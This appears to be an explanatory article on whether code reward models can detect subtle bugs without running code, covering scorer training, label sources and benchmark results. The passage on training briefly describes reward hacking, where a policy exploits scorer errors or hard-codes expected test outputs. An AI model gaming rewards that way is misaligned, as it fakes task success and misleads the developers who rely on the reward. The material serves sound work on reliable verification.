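# Can Reward Models Detect Subtle Bugs in Code Without Running It?

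## Reward models, subtle bugs and what running code adds

A reward model is a neural network that gives an answer a numerical score, with higher scores for better answers. Developers of language models build one when they care about a quality that no simple formula captures, and use its score as a stand-in for that quality. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls reward models "proxy objectives" for this reason. A reward model for code takes a task description and a program and returns a score without running any code.

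The number has two main uses. The first is selection, in which a language model writes several programs for the same task and the developer keeps the one that scores highest. The second is training by reinforcement learning, in which a coding model (the *policy*) writes programs, receives a reward for each, and is updated to make programs like the high-reward ones more likely. Over many rounds, the policy moves towards whatever earns reward, including programs that are rewarded by mistake.

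Unlike an essay or a chat reply, a program can be tested by running it and comparing its outputs with the correct ones. It is still unclear how much of this testing a model can replace by only reading the code, especially when the program is almost correct.

### Scorers, judges and tests

A *scorer* is a reward model that reads a task and a program and returns one number. In the commonest design, which Lambert describes, a small extra layer on top of a language model converts its internal state at the end of the text into the score. Training pushes the better program of each example pair above the worse one, so the scores have meaning only relative to one another. If two programs score r₁ and r₂, the model's probability that the first is better is

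P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Scores of 2.1 and 1.4 give about 67%, and so do scores of 102.1 and 101.4.

Other scorers return something closer to a probability. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) introduces one for coding agents, which are language models that work in a software repository by issuing commands. The scorer reads an agent's *trajectory*, the full record of its steps and their output, and assigns probabilities to the words YES (solved) and NO. The score is the YES probability divided by the sum of the two, so 0.6 for YES and 0.2 for NO would give 0.75.

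A *judge* is a language model that writes its reasoning and then gives a verdict on one or more programs. With one well-known prompt, which Lambert reproduces, the judge writes a short comparison of two answers and then chooses A, B or a tie, under instructions to ignore the answers' order and length. Scorers and judges are both *learned verifiers* and are *execution-free*, meaning no code runs during scoring. Code may well have run earlier, to label the training examples or to produce the command output in a trajectory.

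A *test-based verifier* runs the program on chosen inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a minimal version that saves the program and its tests in a temporary folder, runs the tests with a three-second limit, and returns 1 if all pass and 0 if any fails or the time runs out. When this number is used in training, it is called a *test reward*. The *pass rate*, the share of tests that a program passes, is a finer measure.

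A training algorithm requires only a numeric reward, which can come from any of these. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) uses the same algorithm with reward functions that run the program against tests and with others that get a verdict of 0 or 1 from a general-purpose language model.

One argument for learned verifiers is that testing requires someone to supply test cases and code that can run on its own. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, point out that code without external dependencies is very rare, and that language models asked to write the missing tests often produce brittle or wrong ones. Even so, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than fifty papers, advise developers to base the reward on running the code wherever a task allows it and to use learned scores as a supplement. They reviewed other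 people's designs and ran no new experiments.

### A one-character bug

Suppose the task is to return how many numbers in a list are at least a given number k. A correct Python solution is short.

```python
def count_at_least(numbers, k):
    count = 0
    for x in numbers:
        if x >= k:
            count += 1
    return count
```

Deleting one character changes the condition to `x > k`. For the list [3, 6, 8] and k = 5, both versions return 2. For [3, 5, 8] and k = 5, the right answer is 2, but the faulty version returns 1. The two differ only when an element equals k, which happens a little under one time in ten if the list holds ten whole numbers drawn at random from 1 to 100.

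A *subtle bug* is one that leaves most outputs right and most of the text unchanged. The `>` version of the counting function meets both conditions, but some bugs meet only one. A *one-bug pair* consists of a correct program and a copy with a single small fault, which may still make every output wrong, as when a count starts at 1 instead of 0. A *near miss* is an incorrect program that passes most of its tests, but its text may look nothing like the correct solution. Paul and colleagues' benchmark includes both kinds. Some of its pairs contain a correct solution and a copy with a bug injected by hand, and others contain model-written programs that pass a high proportion of their tests but not all.

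A test exposes the bug only if it includes an element equal to k and the correct expected count. One such test is enough, because the returned count will differ from the expected one. Other tests won't reveal the bug, however many of them pass.

A scorer doesn't need an input that triggers the bug, because the faulty condition is visible in the code. But it must connect one character of the program to the phrase "at least" in the task. The code's style doesn't help, since both versions are tidy, idiomatic Python. If the task had asked for numbers "greater than k", the worse program would have been the better one. A scorer that has learned what good code looks like, but not how to tell whether code does what the task asks, can do no better than chance on this pair.

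A judge can also work through an example in writing. It can take the list [5] and k = 5, trace the faulty version's loop, and find that it returns 0 when the answer should be 1. Like a test writer, the judge has to pick a list that exposes the bug, but it also has to carry out each step correctly, which a computer does automatically.

### Measuring a verifier

*Pairwise accuracy* is how often a learned verifier prefers the correct program in a pair. If the verifier prefers the correct version in seven of ten pairs that differ by one bug, its pairwise accuracy is 70%. Random guessing would average 50%.

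*AUC* drops the restriction to pairs from the same task. It is the probability that a randomly drawn correct item scores above a randomly drawn incorrect one. Take two tasks with one pair each:

| | Correct program | Buggy program |
|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Task B | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Pairwise accuracy here is 100%. The AUC compares each correct program with each buggy one, and the scorer ranks three of the four pairs correctly, so the AUC is 0.75. It gets the fourth pair wrong because the correct program for task B (0.4) scores below the buggy program for task A (0.8).

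When a score is meant as a probability of correctness, its *calibration error* is the average gap between that probability and the share of programs that turn out correct. Shum and colleagues give the example of a score of 0.9 that goes with a 60% chance of being right, a gap of 0.3. If a verifier gave ten programs 0.9 and six were correct, and gave another ten 0.2 and two were correct, its calibration error would be the average of 0.3 and 0, or 0.15. Good calibration does not imply good ranking. A verifier that gives every program 0.5, on a set where half are correct, has a calibration error of zero but cannot distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. Dividing all scores by ten leaves the AUC unchanged but ruins the calibration.

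*Best-of-N* means generating N candidate programs and keeping the one that the verifier ranks first. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual ways of doing this: run every candidate on a set of tests and keep the one with the highest pass rate, or pass each candidate once through a scorer and keep the one with the highest score. If four candidates score 0.81, 0.78, 0.40 and 0.35 and only the second is correct, the selection fails, even though the scorer placed the correct program above two of the three wrong ones. If the top two scores were swapped, the selection would succeed, however badly the scorer ordered the rest.

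### What no checker can do

No method, learned or otherwise, can decide correctness for every program. This follows from a theorem that Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. In modern terms, no general procedure can decide a property of what programs compute unless all programs have the property or none do.

The counting function shows why. Suppose a checker could always tell correctly whether a program solves the counting task. For any program P and any input, we could write a new program that runs P on that input, discards the result, and then counts the elements that are at least k. The new program is correct if P stops, and wrong if P runs forever, because then it never returns an answer. The checker's verdict would therefore settle whether P stops, without anyone running either program. But this is the halting problem, and Alan Turing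 had already shown that no procedure solves it for all programs.

The theorem applies to human reviewers and test suites as much as to scorers, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another. It rules out a procedure that is right on every program, but it doesn't determine how often any of them is wrong. A checker that went wrong on one ordinary program in a billion would be consistent with it. Rice added that "there will exist special methods for particular functions".

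A problem can be undecidable in general and still be easy in most cases. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013) shows this for the halting problem itself, using a standard mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes on a tape with one end. It gives a fast procedure that determines whether a program halts for almost all programs, with the share approaching 100% as programs grow. The procedure works because a random program nearly always runs off the end of the tape early, which stops the computation. The proof fails for a tape without ends, a limitation that Hamkins and Miasnikov call unsatisfactory. Scorers are also not asked about random programs, so the result is not evidence that they do well.

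Work on real software is more relevant. *Proving Program Termination* (Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, 2011) describes a method for proving that programs stop, and reports that it can scale to large programs. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the method need not reach a verdict on every program. A scorer need not be right about every program either, and how often it is right on the programs that people and models actually write has to be measured.

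Finite tests are incomplete for a more everyday reason, given by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show ...". The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* rightly qualifies this by noting that if a function has finitely many possible inputs, testing them all does prove it correct. Even when the inputs are infinite, a passed test settles the inputs it covers. For the counting function, combining lists of up to three digits with every k from 0 to 9 gives 11,110 cases, which a computer can run in a moment. Those cases would catch the `>` bug many times over, but they would prove nothing about lists of four digits, and each case needs a correct expected answer to check against.

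Running code can prove that a program is wrong, since one failure on a valid test is enough, but a pass proves only that the program is right on that input. A learned verifier's score may be good evidence, but it doesn't prove that the program is right or wrong.

### Ranking, accepting and training

A verifier can be tested on whether it ranks two programs correctly, whether it correctly accepts or rejects a single program, and whether it stays reliable when a policy trains against it. Good results on one of these tests do not guarantee good results on the others.

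Ranking is the easiest setting for a scorer. Both programs answer the same task, so anything that raises or lowers scores for the whole task cancels out when the two are compared. With a single program, nothing cancels out, and someone has to choose a cut-off. In the table above, a cut-off of 0.5 accepts the buggy program for task A and rejects the correct one for task B, although the scorer ranked both pairs perfectly. Scorers of the relative kind that Lambert describes are especially prone to this problem, because they learn from comparisons that stay the same when a constant is added to every score for a task. A test-based verifier has a built-in cut-off, since a program either passes or fails, but its weak point is the choice of tests.

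As training pushes the policy towards high scores, it produces programs that may be unlike any in the scorer's training data, and some may exploit the scorer's mistakes. Raising the reward without doing the task better is called *reward hacking*. Tests are vulnerable too, since a program can pass known tests by storing their expected outputs. But running code filters out some bad programs that a scorer might reward. Zhu and colleagues warn that a scorer may give unpredictably high scores to plausible-looking code with invalid syntax, which would fail immediately if run. They therefore check each program's syntax before scoring it and set the reward to zero if the check fails.

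Shum and colleagues found that one of their verifiers selected well but worked badly as a training reward. Two of their scorers improved best-of-N selection by almost the same amount, 4.7% and 4.5%. When each supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, the first produced steady improvement, while the second made training unstable until it collapsed. The second scorer's AUC was 0.095 lower, and its calibration error was about three times as large. Shum and colleagues argue that selection depends only on which candidate comes first, whereas training uses the score of every trajectory, including near misses. Both scorers were early and small-scale, and they differed in both ranking and calibration, so the comparison doesn't show whether worse ranking or worse calibration caused the collapse.

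## How code scorers are trained and where their labels come from

A scorer learns what counts as correct from its training examples, so two scorers with the same architecture can reward different programs if they were trained on different examples. Each example has a label that marks one program as better than another or a single program as right or wrong. A scorer can learn to spot small bugs only if the examples contain such bugs and the labels on them are mostly right.

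### From text to a number

A code scorer usually starts as a language model that can already write code. In *ACECODER*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a coding model with seven billion weights, into a scorer called AceCodeRM.

The input is the task followed by the program, split into tokens, which are short strings such as a word or `>=`. The model is a transformer, a neural network that represents each token as a list of numbers and updates each list layer by layer, using the earlier tokens. After the last layer, the final token's list can carry information about the whole text. AceCodeRM multiplies each number in that list by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the score.

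The two versions of the counting function from the previous section differ only in one token, `>=` or `>`. Any difference between their scores has to start at that token and pass through the layers to the end of the text. Training has to teach the model to score the correct version higher.

### Learning from pairs

Most scorers learn from pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, named after two statisticians who published a method for ranking things by paired comparison in 1952. If r⁺ is the score of the better program and r⁻ the score of the worse one, the loss is

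L = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

Here σ is the function from the previous section that turns the gap between two scores into a probability, and the logarithm is the natural one. Suppose the scorer gives the correct counting function 2.1 and the `>` version 1.9. The probability is 55% and the loss is about 0.60. Other scores give other losses:

| Correct program | Buggy program | Probability of preferring the correct one | Loss |
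|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1.9 | 55% | 0.60 |
| 1.9 | 2.1 | 45% | 0.80 |
| 4.9 | 1.9 | 95% | 0.05 |

Each training step adjusts the weights to widen the gap, with a strength equal to one minus the probability. This strength is 0.45 in the first row and about 0.05 in the last, so training concentrates on the pairs that the scorer still gets wrong or barely gets right.

The loss doesn't depend on how much better one program is than the other. A pair in which the worse program fails one of sixteen tests counts the same as a pair in which it fails fifteen.

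The similarity of the two programs affects what the scorer learns. If they differ only by one bug, the scorer can lower its loss only by responding to that bug. If the worse program is a separate attempt, with different variable names, comments and a different loop, the scorer can lower its loss by responding to any feature that tends to accompany failure. It may learn to find bugs from such pairs, but it may also learn what weak attempts usually look like.

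### Learning from single examples

The other common design trains on individual attempts rather than pairs. Shum and colleagues show the model a single trajectory from a coding agent and train it to output YES if the agent solved the task and NO if it didn't. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct word. If the model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.2, the loss is 0.51 if the agent succeeded and 1.61 if it failed.

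The trained model scores a new trajectory without generating text. The score is P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)), which equals σ(log P(YES) − log P(NO)). This is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry loss, but it compares two words about one program instead of two programs.

Training on single examples can use every labelled attempt, even when all attempts at a task failed. Training on pairs requires a better and a worse attempt at the same task. Zeng and colleagues could form at least one usable pair for only 46,618 of their 87,149 questions.

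The mix of successes and failures in the training data also affects the scores. When Shum and colleagues kept the amount of data fixed but changed the mix from two successes per failure to one success per eight failures, AUC fell only from 0.805 to 0.778, but calibration error rose from 0.080 to 0.349. Calibration probably worsened because a model trained mostly on failures predicts low chances of success, whereas the agent in this test solved about half its tasks.

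The amount of training data also mattered. A scorer trained on 500 trajectories had a calibration error of 0.481, seven times that of one trained on 100,000. When the scorer was trained on fewer than 5,000 examples, best-of-N selection could get worse as N grew, because more candidates meant more chances for a wrong one to get an unusually high score and be selected.

### Labels from people and language models

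The labels can come from someone's opinion of which answer is better. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs from public datasets, kept 26 million, and trained a family of general-purpose scorers with the plain Bradley–Terry loss. They estimate that 32.7% of the prompts concern coding and debugging.

The labels were checked in two stages. In the first, which covered under a million pairs, fewer than twenty annotators followed a written protocol. For code, they were instructed to have a language model run the program and check the result, but they made the final judgement themselves. Language models then labelled further pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. In the second stage, language models and already trained scorers filtered the remaining labels without human involvement.

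To see how reliable the labelling methods were, Liu and colleagues applied each one to pairs that already had a verified human label. For pairs with an objectively better answer, the agreement was:

| Who labelled | Agreement with the verified label |
|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% |
| People without language models | 81% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt | 93% |

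The objective pairs include factual and mathematical questions as well as code, and the methods were checked against an earlier human verdict rather than a test suite. The best method disagreed with this verified label on about one pair in fourteen, and there is no reason to expect fewer errors on small bugs.

The scorer's average on general benchmarks rose by 3.2 points when people labelled pairs using the full protocol, with search engines and language models, but by only 0.4 points when they labelled them unaided.

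For the counting function, running the code helps an annotator only if the run includes an element equal to k. Otherwise both versions look fine, and the annotator may choose the one with the clearer explanation. The second stage keeps a label when the automatic checkers agree with it, so it won't correct the mistake if they all miss the bug too.

### Labels from tests

Test results are a more direct source of labels. Developers run the code to produce training labels instead of running it at scoring time, so any fault in the tests becomes a fault in the labels.

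Missing tests and wrong tests affect the scorer differently. Suppose no test for the counting function includes an element equal to k. Both versions pass every test, so they never form a pair, and the scorer learns nothing about this bug. The `>` version may also appear in other pairs as an example of a good program. Now suppose one test expects 1 for the list [3, 5, 8] and k = 5, where the right answer is 2. The correct program fails this test and the buggy one passes, so the scorer is trained to prefer the buggy program.

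Zeng and colleagues had no human-written tests, so they gave about 124,000 existing coding questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which rewrote each question and wrote about twenty tests for it without running anything. Many of these tests were wrong, so the team had a stronger coding model write one program per question and deleted every test that the program failed. They also dropped questions left with fewer than five tests. This left 1.38 million tests, about sixteen per question.

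The filter removes many wrong tests, but it relies on a single program. If that program used `>` in the counting task, the filter would delete the tests that expose the bug and keep the rest.

The software repositories that coding agents work on have their own tests, but these are not always better. Shum and colleagues label a trajectory by running tests that failed before the repair and should pass after it. They note that tests from real repositories are often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the reported problem. A correct repair can get a NO label because it differs from the one the test writer had in mind.

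### Which programs form a pair

With tests in hand, the developer still has to decide which programs to pair. Zeng and colleagues sampled sixteen programs per question from the model that they were turning into a scorer, and kept a pair only if it met three conditions:

- the preferred program passes more than 80% of the tests
- its pass rate is more than 40 percentage points above the other's
- the rejected program passes at least one test

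They required a wide gap in pass rate because a small one may not mean that one program is more correct. They excluded programs that pass nothing because many failed because of a small syntax error or a missing package. These rules left about 307,000 pairs.

Zhu and colleagues used a stricter rule for their scorer, CodeScaler. A program is a positive example if it passes every test and a negative one otherwise. The programs came from a reinforcement learning run that trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a general language model, on 24,000 problems with rewards based on tests. They saved the eight attempts the model made each time it was given a problem, discarded those from the first 100 of 250 training steps, and built 52,574 pairs from the rest. Because the model was improving during the run, the attempts cover a wide range of quality.

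They also trained a variant that counted any program with a pass rate above 0.7 as positive. The counting task shows most clearly how the three rules affect small bugs. Suppose it has sixteen tests, two of which include an element equal to k. The correct program passes all sixteen, and the `>` version passes fourteen. Suppose a version that skips the first element passes six. A version that starts counting at 1 passes none.

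| Preferred program | Rejected program | AceCodeRM | CodeScaler, strict | CodeScaler, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (16) | `>` version (14) | no pair | pair | no pair |
| Correct (16) | Starts at 1 (0) | no pair | pair | pair |
| `>` version (14) | Skips first element (6) | pair | no pair | pair |
| Correct (16) | Skips first element (6) | pair | pair | pair |

AceCodeRM's rule excludes both one-bug pairs in the first two rows. A program that passes 60% or more of its tests can never be the rejected one, because the preferred program would have to pass more than 100%. The `>` version can therefore enter the training data only as an example of good code. AceCodeRM may still learn something about boundary conditions from pairs with larger failures, but its labels never mark a program that passes fourteen tests out of sixteen as wrong.

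The strict rule fixes this, but it relies on every test being correct. A single wrong expected value turns a correct program into a negative example. Zeng and colleagues' looser rule would often tolerate such an error, since a correct program that fails one test in sixteen still passes 94% of them. Their rule therefore makes some sense for tests that a language model wrote.

Zhu and colleagues could use the strict rule because their tests were better. Every problem in their set has at least five tests and an official solution that passes all of them. In best-of-8 selection, the strict version of CodeScaler averaged 42.88 over four benchmarks, against 42.41 for the 0.7 version. It was ahead on all four, but only slightly. The largest gap, 0.94 points on CodeContests, corresponds to about two of its 239 problems. When the two versions provided the rewards for reinforcement learning, the strict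 one was again ahead on average but behind on two of the four benchmarks.

These results somewhat favor strict labels, but they are not conclusive. They also come from verified tests, so they don't show which rule is better when many of the tests are wrong.

### Verified and synthetic tests

Zhu and colleagues made a separate comparison of test quality. They trained a second scorer on programs from KodCode, a dataset in which a language model wrote both the solutions and the tests, and a problem stayed in if the two agreed. They then used each scorer to train the same policy on a third dataset. The share of the policy's programs that were correct was higher with the scorer built on verified tests:

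| Benchmark | Scorer from synthetic tests | Scorer from verified tests |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 23.79 | 24.50 |
| CodeContests | 28.19 | 30.75 |
| CodeForces | 11.58 | 15.95 |

The gap on CodeForces is large enough to take seriously, but the two scorers were trained on different problems as well as different tests, so the problems may explain some of the gap. The comparison also measures the final policy's performance, not how often each scorer caught a bug.

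Another synthetic dataset, rStarCoder, shows how a bad label can arise. To create its tests, sixteen programs written by a language model were run on each input, and the majority output became the expected one. Inputs on which too few programs agreed tended to be dropped, and these are often the hardest. One task asks for the number of ways to plant a flowerbed, for any n from 3 to 30, but its tests stop at n = 9. Zhu and colleagues wrote a solution that tries the possibilities one by one. It passes every test, so it would be labeled correct, but it would never finish in time at n = 30. Counting its branches gives about 33,000 paths at n = 9 and more than 10¹⁷ at n = 30.

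### Solutions to the wrong problem

CodeScaler's data also includes programs written for a different problem as negative examples. Zhu and colleagues added these to about 30% of the data to stop a policy from earning reward with good code that ignores the task. Adding them raised AUC from 0.911 to 0.990 on a held-out set that included such mismatches. Raising the share to 50% brought no further gain.

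To catch the `>` bug, a scorer has to check the program against the task. This training teaches that skill, but at a much coarser level. A scorer can use vocabulary to tell that a graph-colouring program doesn't fit a counting task, but the `>` version matches its task in everything except one comparison.

Zhu and colleagues also started CodeScaler from an existing scorer, one of the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, so its final weights reflect millions of general preferences as well as the test results.

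### Repairs and inserted bugs

A developer can also look from the outset for pairs that differ by a small fault. Paul and colleagues assembled more than 350,000 code pairs for their Themis-RM scorers. The pairs cover correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security, so only some of them concern bugs.

The largest source, with 126,586 pairs, is GitHub commits, which are saved changes to a software project. In each pair, the version after the change is the preferred one. Paul and colleagues used only commits that changed a single file and that the project accepted and never reversed. They searched for bug fixes using terms such as "edge case" and "fix loop", then kept a change only if several language models agreed that it had one clear purpose.

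Commits contain mistakes that programmers actually made, which neither a made-up test nor a language model can guarantee. Their weakness is that they don't come with a task description, so a language model wrote one afterwards from the two versions of the code. Its instructions were to write a description equally likely to lead an experienced developer to either version.

For some bugs, requiring the description to fit both versions removes the information that makes one of them wrong. Suppose a commit changed `>` to `>=` in the counting function. A description that says "at least k" fits only the new version, so it is not allowed. A description that fits both must be vague about elements equal to k, and then neither version is wrong. The scorer can still learn what repairs tend to look like, such as an added check for an empty list. Crashes are less affected than faults that depend on one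 word of the task, because a crash is wrong under almost any description.

Inserted bugs avoid this problem. Paul and colleagues made 54,969 pairs of working and buggy programs by giving a language model a task and a working solution and asking it to add functional or logical errors. The model had to keep the code's visible structure as far as possible and leave no hint of the error in names or comments. The task stays the same, and the two programs share most of their text. Of all the sources here, this one comes closest to supplying one-bug pairs in bulk, and it should produce programs like the `>` version.

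Its labels are correct only if the language model actually broke the program. The filters that Paul and colleagues describe remove overlong, trivial and duplicate examples, but none runs the altered code. If an edit leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, the scorer learns to penalise a harmless difference. The instructions also allow small syntax errors, which any compiler would find. Errors that a model makes on request may also differ from those it makes by accident.

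The collection also includes a few near misses. Paul and colleagues took 2,896 pairs from CodeScaler's data in which the rejected program passes most but not all of its tests.

### Themis's two stages and added loss terms

Paul and colleagues trained their scorers first on more than 110,000 general preference pairs, mostly about whether an answer is relevant, helpful and harmless, and then on the code pairs. In most examples, an instruction named the one quality to judge, so a faster but less readable program could win under one instruction and lose under another.

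Both stages used the Bradley–Terry loss with two additions:

L = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) − λ log p(y⁺ | x) + μ (r⁺ + r⁻)²

The λ term is the ordinary language-model loss on the preferred program y⁺, given the task x. It preserves the network's ability to write the better program while it learns to score, which should limit drift in its internal representations. Paul and colleagues set λ to 0.4 in the first stage and 0.25 in the second.

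The μ term keeps scores near zero, which matters when comparing scores across tasks. Scores of 2.1 and 1.9 have the same Bradley–Terry loss as scores of 0.1 and −0.1, but the squared sum is 16 for the first pair and 0 for the second. The paper's formula puts a minus sign on this term, which would reward large scores, but the term's stated purpose requires a plus sign. The weight has to be small, because accuracy fell when Paul and colleagues tried μ at 0.1 and 0.5.

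They measured the effect of these choices on their eight-billion-weight scorer, using the correctness pairs of their own benchmark:

| Training of the 8B scorer | Pairwise accuracy on correctness |
|---|---|
| Full recipe | 91.75% |
| Without the added loss terms | 89.43% |
| Without the added terms or the first stage | 86.43% |
| Full recipe, but only correctness pairs in the second stage | 90.31% |

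The two added terms together contribute 2.3 points, and the general preferences contribute another 3.0. Paul and colleagues removed both terms at once, so it's unclear which one helped. Pairs about speed, readability and other qualities also seem to improve correctness judgments, by 1.4 points, perhaps because commits that improve those qualities often change what the code does. The ablations don't test the commits and the inserted bugs separately, so it's unknown how much each helps in finding small faults.

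## Choosing between a correct program and a buggy one

The most direct test of a scorer is to give it a correct program and a buggy copy and see which it scores higher. On the best-known set of such pairs, good scorers now score the correct program higher more than 95% of the time, so they can respond to a small bug without running any code. They are less reliable on bugs that programmers made by accident. Several of the same scorers rate the repaired program above the buggy one in 81% to 86% of pairs from programming contests and 65% to 77% of pairs from software projects, compared with 50% for guessing. On near misses, their results are consistent with guessing.

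### Bugs inserted by hand

The best-known pairs come from HumanEval, a collection of 164 short Python exercises, each with a reference solution and tests. In *OctoPack*, Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023) expanded it to six languages (Python, JavaScript, Java, Go, C++ and Rust) as HumanEvalPack. They added a bug by hand to each of the 984 correct solutions. Every buggy function still runs but fails at least one test. The bugs for a given exercise are as similar as possible across the languages.

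The first exercise asks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The bug removes a call to `abs`, the function that drops a minus sign:

```python
distance = abs(a - b)   # correct
distance = a - b        # buggy
```

The function compares every number with every other one, in both orders. Without `abs`, one of the two differences is always zero or negative, which is below any positive threshold. The buggy version therefore returns True for every list with at least two numbers, even when the correct answer is False.

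The two programs in each HumanEvalPack pair thus differ by one bug, but the buggy one is not necessarily a near miss, because a small edit can have a large effect on the output. Some bugs leave out necessary logic, some add logic that causes errors, and the rest use a wrong value, operator, variable or function. The `>` in the counting function would be a wrong operator.

These bugs were hard for the models of 2023 to repair. GPT-4 wrote 86.6% of the Python functions correctly from scratch but repaired only 47.0% of the buggy ones, even when given the tests. Bugs that required removing excess code were the hardest to repair. Many models returned the buggy function unchanged, though a failed repair doesn't prove that a model missed the bug.

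*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin et al., 2024) turned the collection into a test for reward models. It pairs the correct and buggy functions for each exercise in each language, with the correct one as the preferred answer and the buggy one as the rejected answer. The two often differ by only one or two tokens.

The benchmark's reasoning section is half code pairs and half maths answers. Early scores on this section ranged from 35% to 97% across more than 80 models. ArmoRM, a scorer with eight billion weights, reached 97.3%. Starling-RM-34B, with more than four times as many weights, scored 88.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, used as a judge, scored 84.9%.

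HumanEvalPack has since become a common source of test material, and *RM-Bench* (2024) takes its code prompts from it. But HumanEvalPack no longer separates good reward models from mediocre ones. In tests by Paul and colleagues, even the smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, picked the correct program in 94% of the pairs.

### A broader set of bugs

Paul and colleagues built a larger benchmark, Themis-CodeRewardBench, and published it in May 2026. It has about 8,900 pairs in eight languages: C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. The pairs cover correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security. The correctness part has 4,778 pairs from six sources:

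- **HumanEvalPack**: 628 of the pairs described above, in five languages.
- **MDEval**: 134 pairs of buggy and fixed programs that annotators prepared by hand, taking GitHub code as a model.
- **DebugEval**: 724 pairs based on exercises from LeetCode, a site for practising coding interviews.
- **RunBugRun**: 2,430 repairs from programming contests, in seven languages. Each pair contains a person's faulty program and a repaired one.
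- **GitHub commits**: 825 bug fixes from software projects, with the version after the fix as the preferred one.
- **MBPP+Fix (Hard)**: 37 Python pairs in which a language model's program passes many of its tests but not all.

The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent for the scorers whose training the previous section described. Skywork-V2-8B is the version of Liu and colleagues' general-purpose scorer built on the language model Qwen3-8B.

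| Scorer | HumanEvalPack | MDEval | DebugEval | Contest repairs | Repair commits | Near misses | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM-32B | 99.8 | 95.5 | 98.3 | 92.0 | 93.2 | 89.2 | 94.3 |
| Themis-RM-8B | 98.6 | 94.0 | 97.2 | 89.5 | 89.3 | 62.2 | 91.8 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 99.0 | 94.8 | 97.5 | 85.6 | 75.9 | 43.2 | 87.4 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 98.9 | 94.8 | 97.5 | 84.9 | 77.5 | 37.8 | 87.3 |
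| CodeScaler-4B | 98.1 | 95.5 | 97.4 | 83.1 | 73.2 | 48.6 | 85.6 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 96.2 | 91.8 | 95.9 | 80.7 | 65.1 | 59.5 | 82.5 |

The last column counts every pair equally, so contest repairs make up half its weight. AceCodeRM-7B, which scores 82.5% in that column, is wrong on one HumanEvalPack pair in 26 but on more than one repair commit in three.

Extra training on code made little difference to some scorers. CodeScaler-8B beats Skywork-V2-8B, the kind of scorer it started from, by only eight pairs out of 4,778. At 4B and 1.7B, CodeScaler is slightly behind the Skywork scorer of the same size. The benchmark may understate what CodeScaler learned, because few of the pairs resemble its training data, which was a model's own attempts at contest problems. Still, training on strict labels from tests did not make CodeScaler better at spotting bugs in general.

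AceCodeRM-7B handles hand-inserted bugs well, even though its training rule never marked a program that passed 60% or more of its tests as worse. Much of this ability probably comes from the coding model that Zeng and colleagues built it from. Accuracy rises with size among the Themis and Skywork scorers, but AceCodeRM-32B gets only 73.7% overall and 43.2% on repair commits, well below the 7B version.

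The programming language seems to matter less than the source of the bug. Across all five qualities, CodeScaler-8B scores from 76% on Python to 85% on Go, and Themis-RM-8B scores from 88% to 92%. The mix of sources differs by language, so even these gaps may not come from the languages themselves.

Scorers trained on only one language do worse on others. Paul and colleagues trained one version of their 8B scorer on 50,000 Python pairs and another on 50,000 pairs spread over all eight languages. The two versions scored about the same on Python (86.0% for the Python-only version and 85.2% for the multilingual one), but on C++ the Python-only version scored 69.8% and the multilingual one 83.6%.

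### Why accidental bugs are harder

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), an OpenAI study, found that bugs inserted on purpose were harder for people to catch than naturally occurring ones, and more severe on average. Both kinds were in ChatGPT answers. Contractors had added the inserted bugs, while the natural bugs came from answers in which a reviewer had already noticed a problem. This makes natural bugs look somewhat easier to catch than they are, because a bug that no reviewer noticed could not enter that set.

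The sources in Themis-CodeRewardBench differ in much more than how the bugs arose. HumanEvalPack's functions are short, tidy and clearly specified. A contest program may be long and idiosyncratic, and fixing it may take several edits. DebugEval draws partly on *DebugBench* (2024), whose examples include missing colons, snippets with four separate bugs, and bugs that are unlikely to occur in practice. If pairs like these remain in DebugEval, they should be easy for a scorer, and a compiler would catch some of them anyway.

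Repair commits have a more basic problem because some of their task descriptions may leave neither version wrong. As with the Themis training data, a language model wrote these descriptions and had to make either version plausible. The label is based on the project accepting the change, not on a test that one version fails. When a scorer gets 65% of these pairs right, the other 35% may therefore include bugs it missed, changes that the description doesn't justify, and fixes that weren't improvements.

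Contest repairs are better evidence because they come from mistakes people actually made, on tasks with a definite right answer, and there are enough of them to measure accuracy within about two percentage points. AceCodeRM-7B is wrong on roughly one in five and CodeScaler-8B on one in seven. Both models do far better than guessing, but much worse than their HumanEvalPack results would suggest.

Accuracy by type of bug would be more informative still, because a scorer can do well on HumanEvalPack overall but poorly on one type. CodeScaler-4B gets 12 of the 628 pairs wrong. If all 12 errors involved one type of bug that made up a tenth of the pairs, its accuracy on that type would be only about 81%. Paul and colleagues give one score per source, so it's unclear whether operator bugs, such as a wrong `>`, are among the easy ones.

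### How much 37 near misses can show

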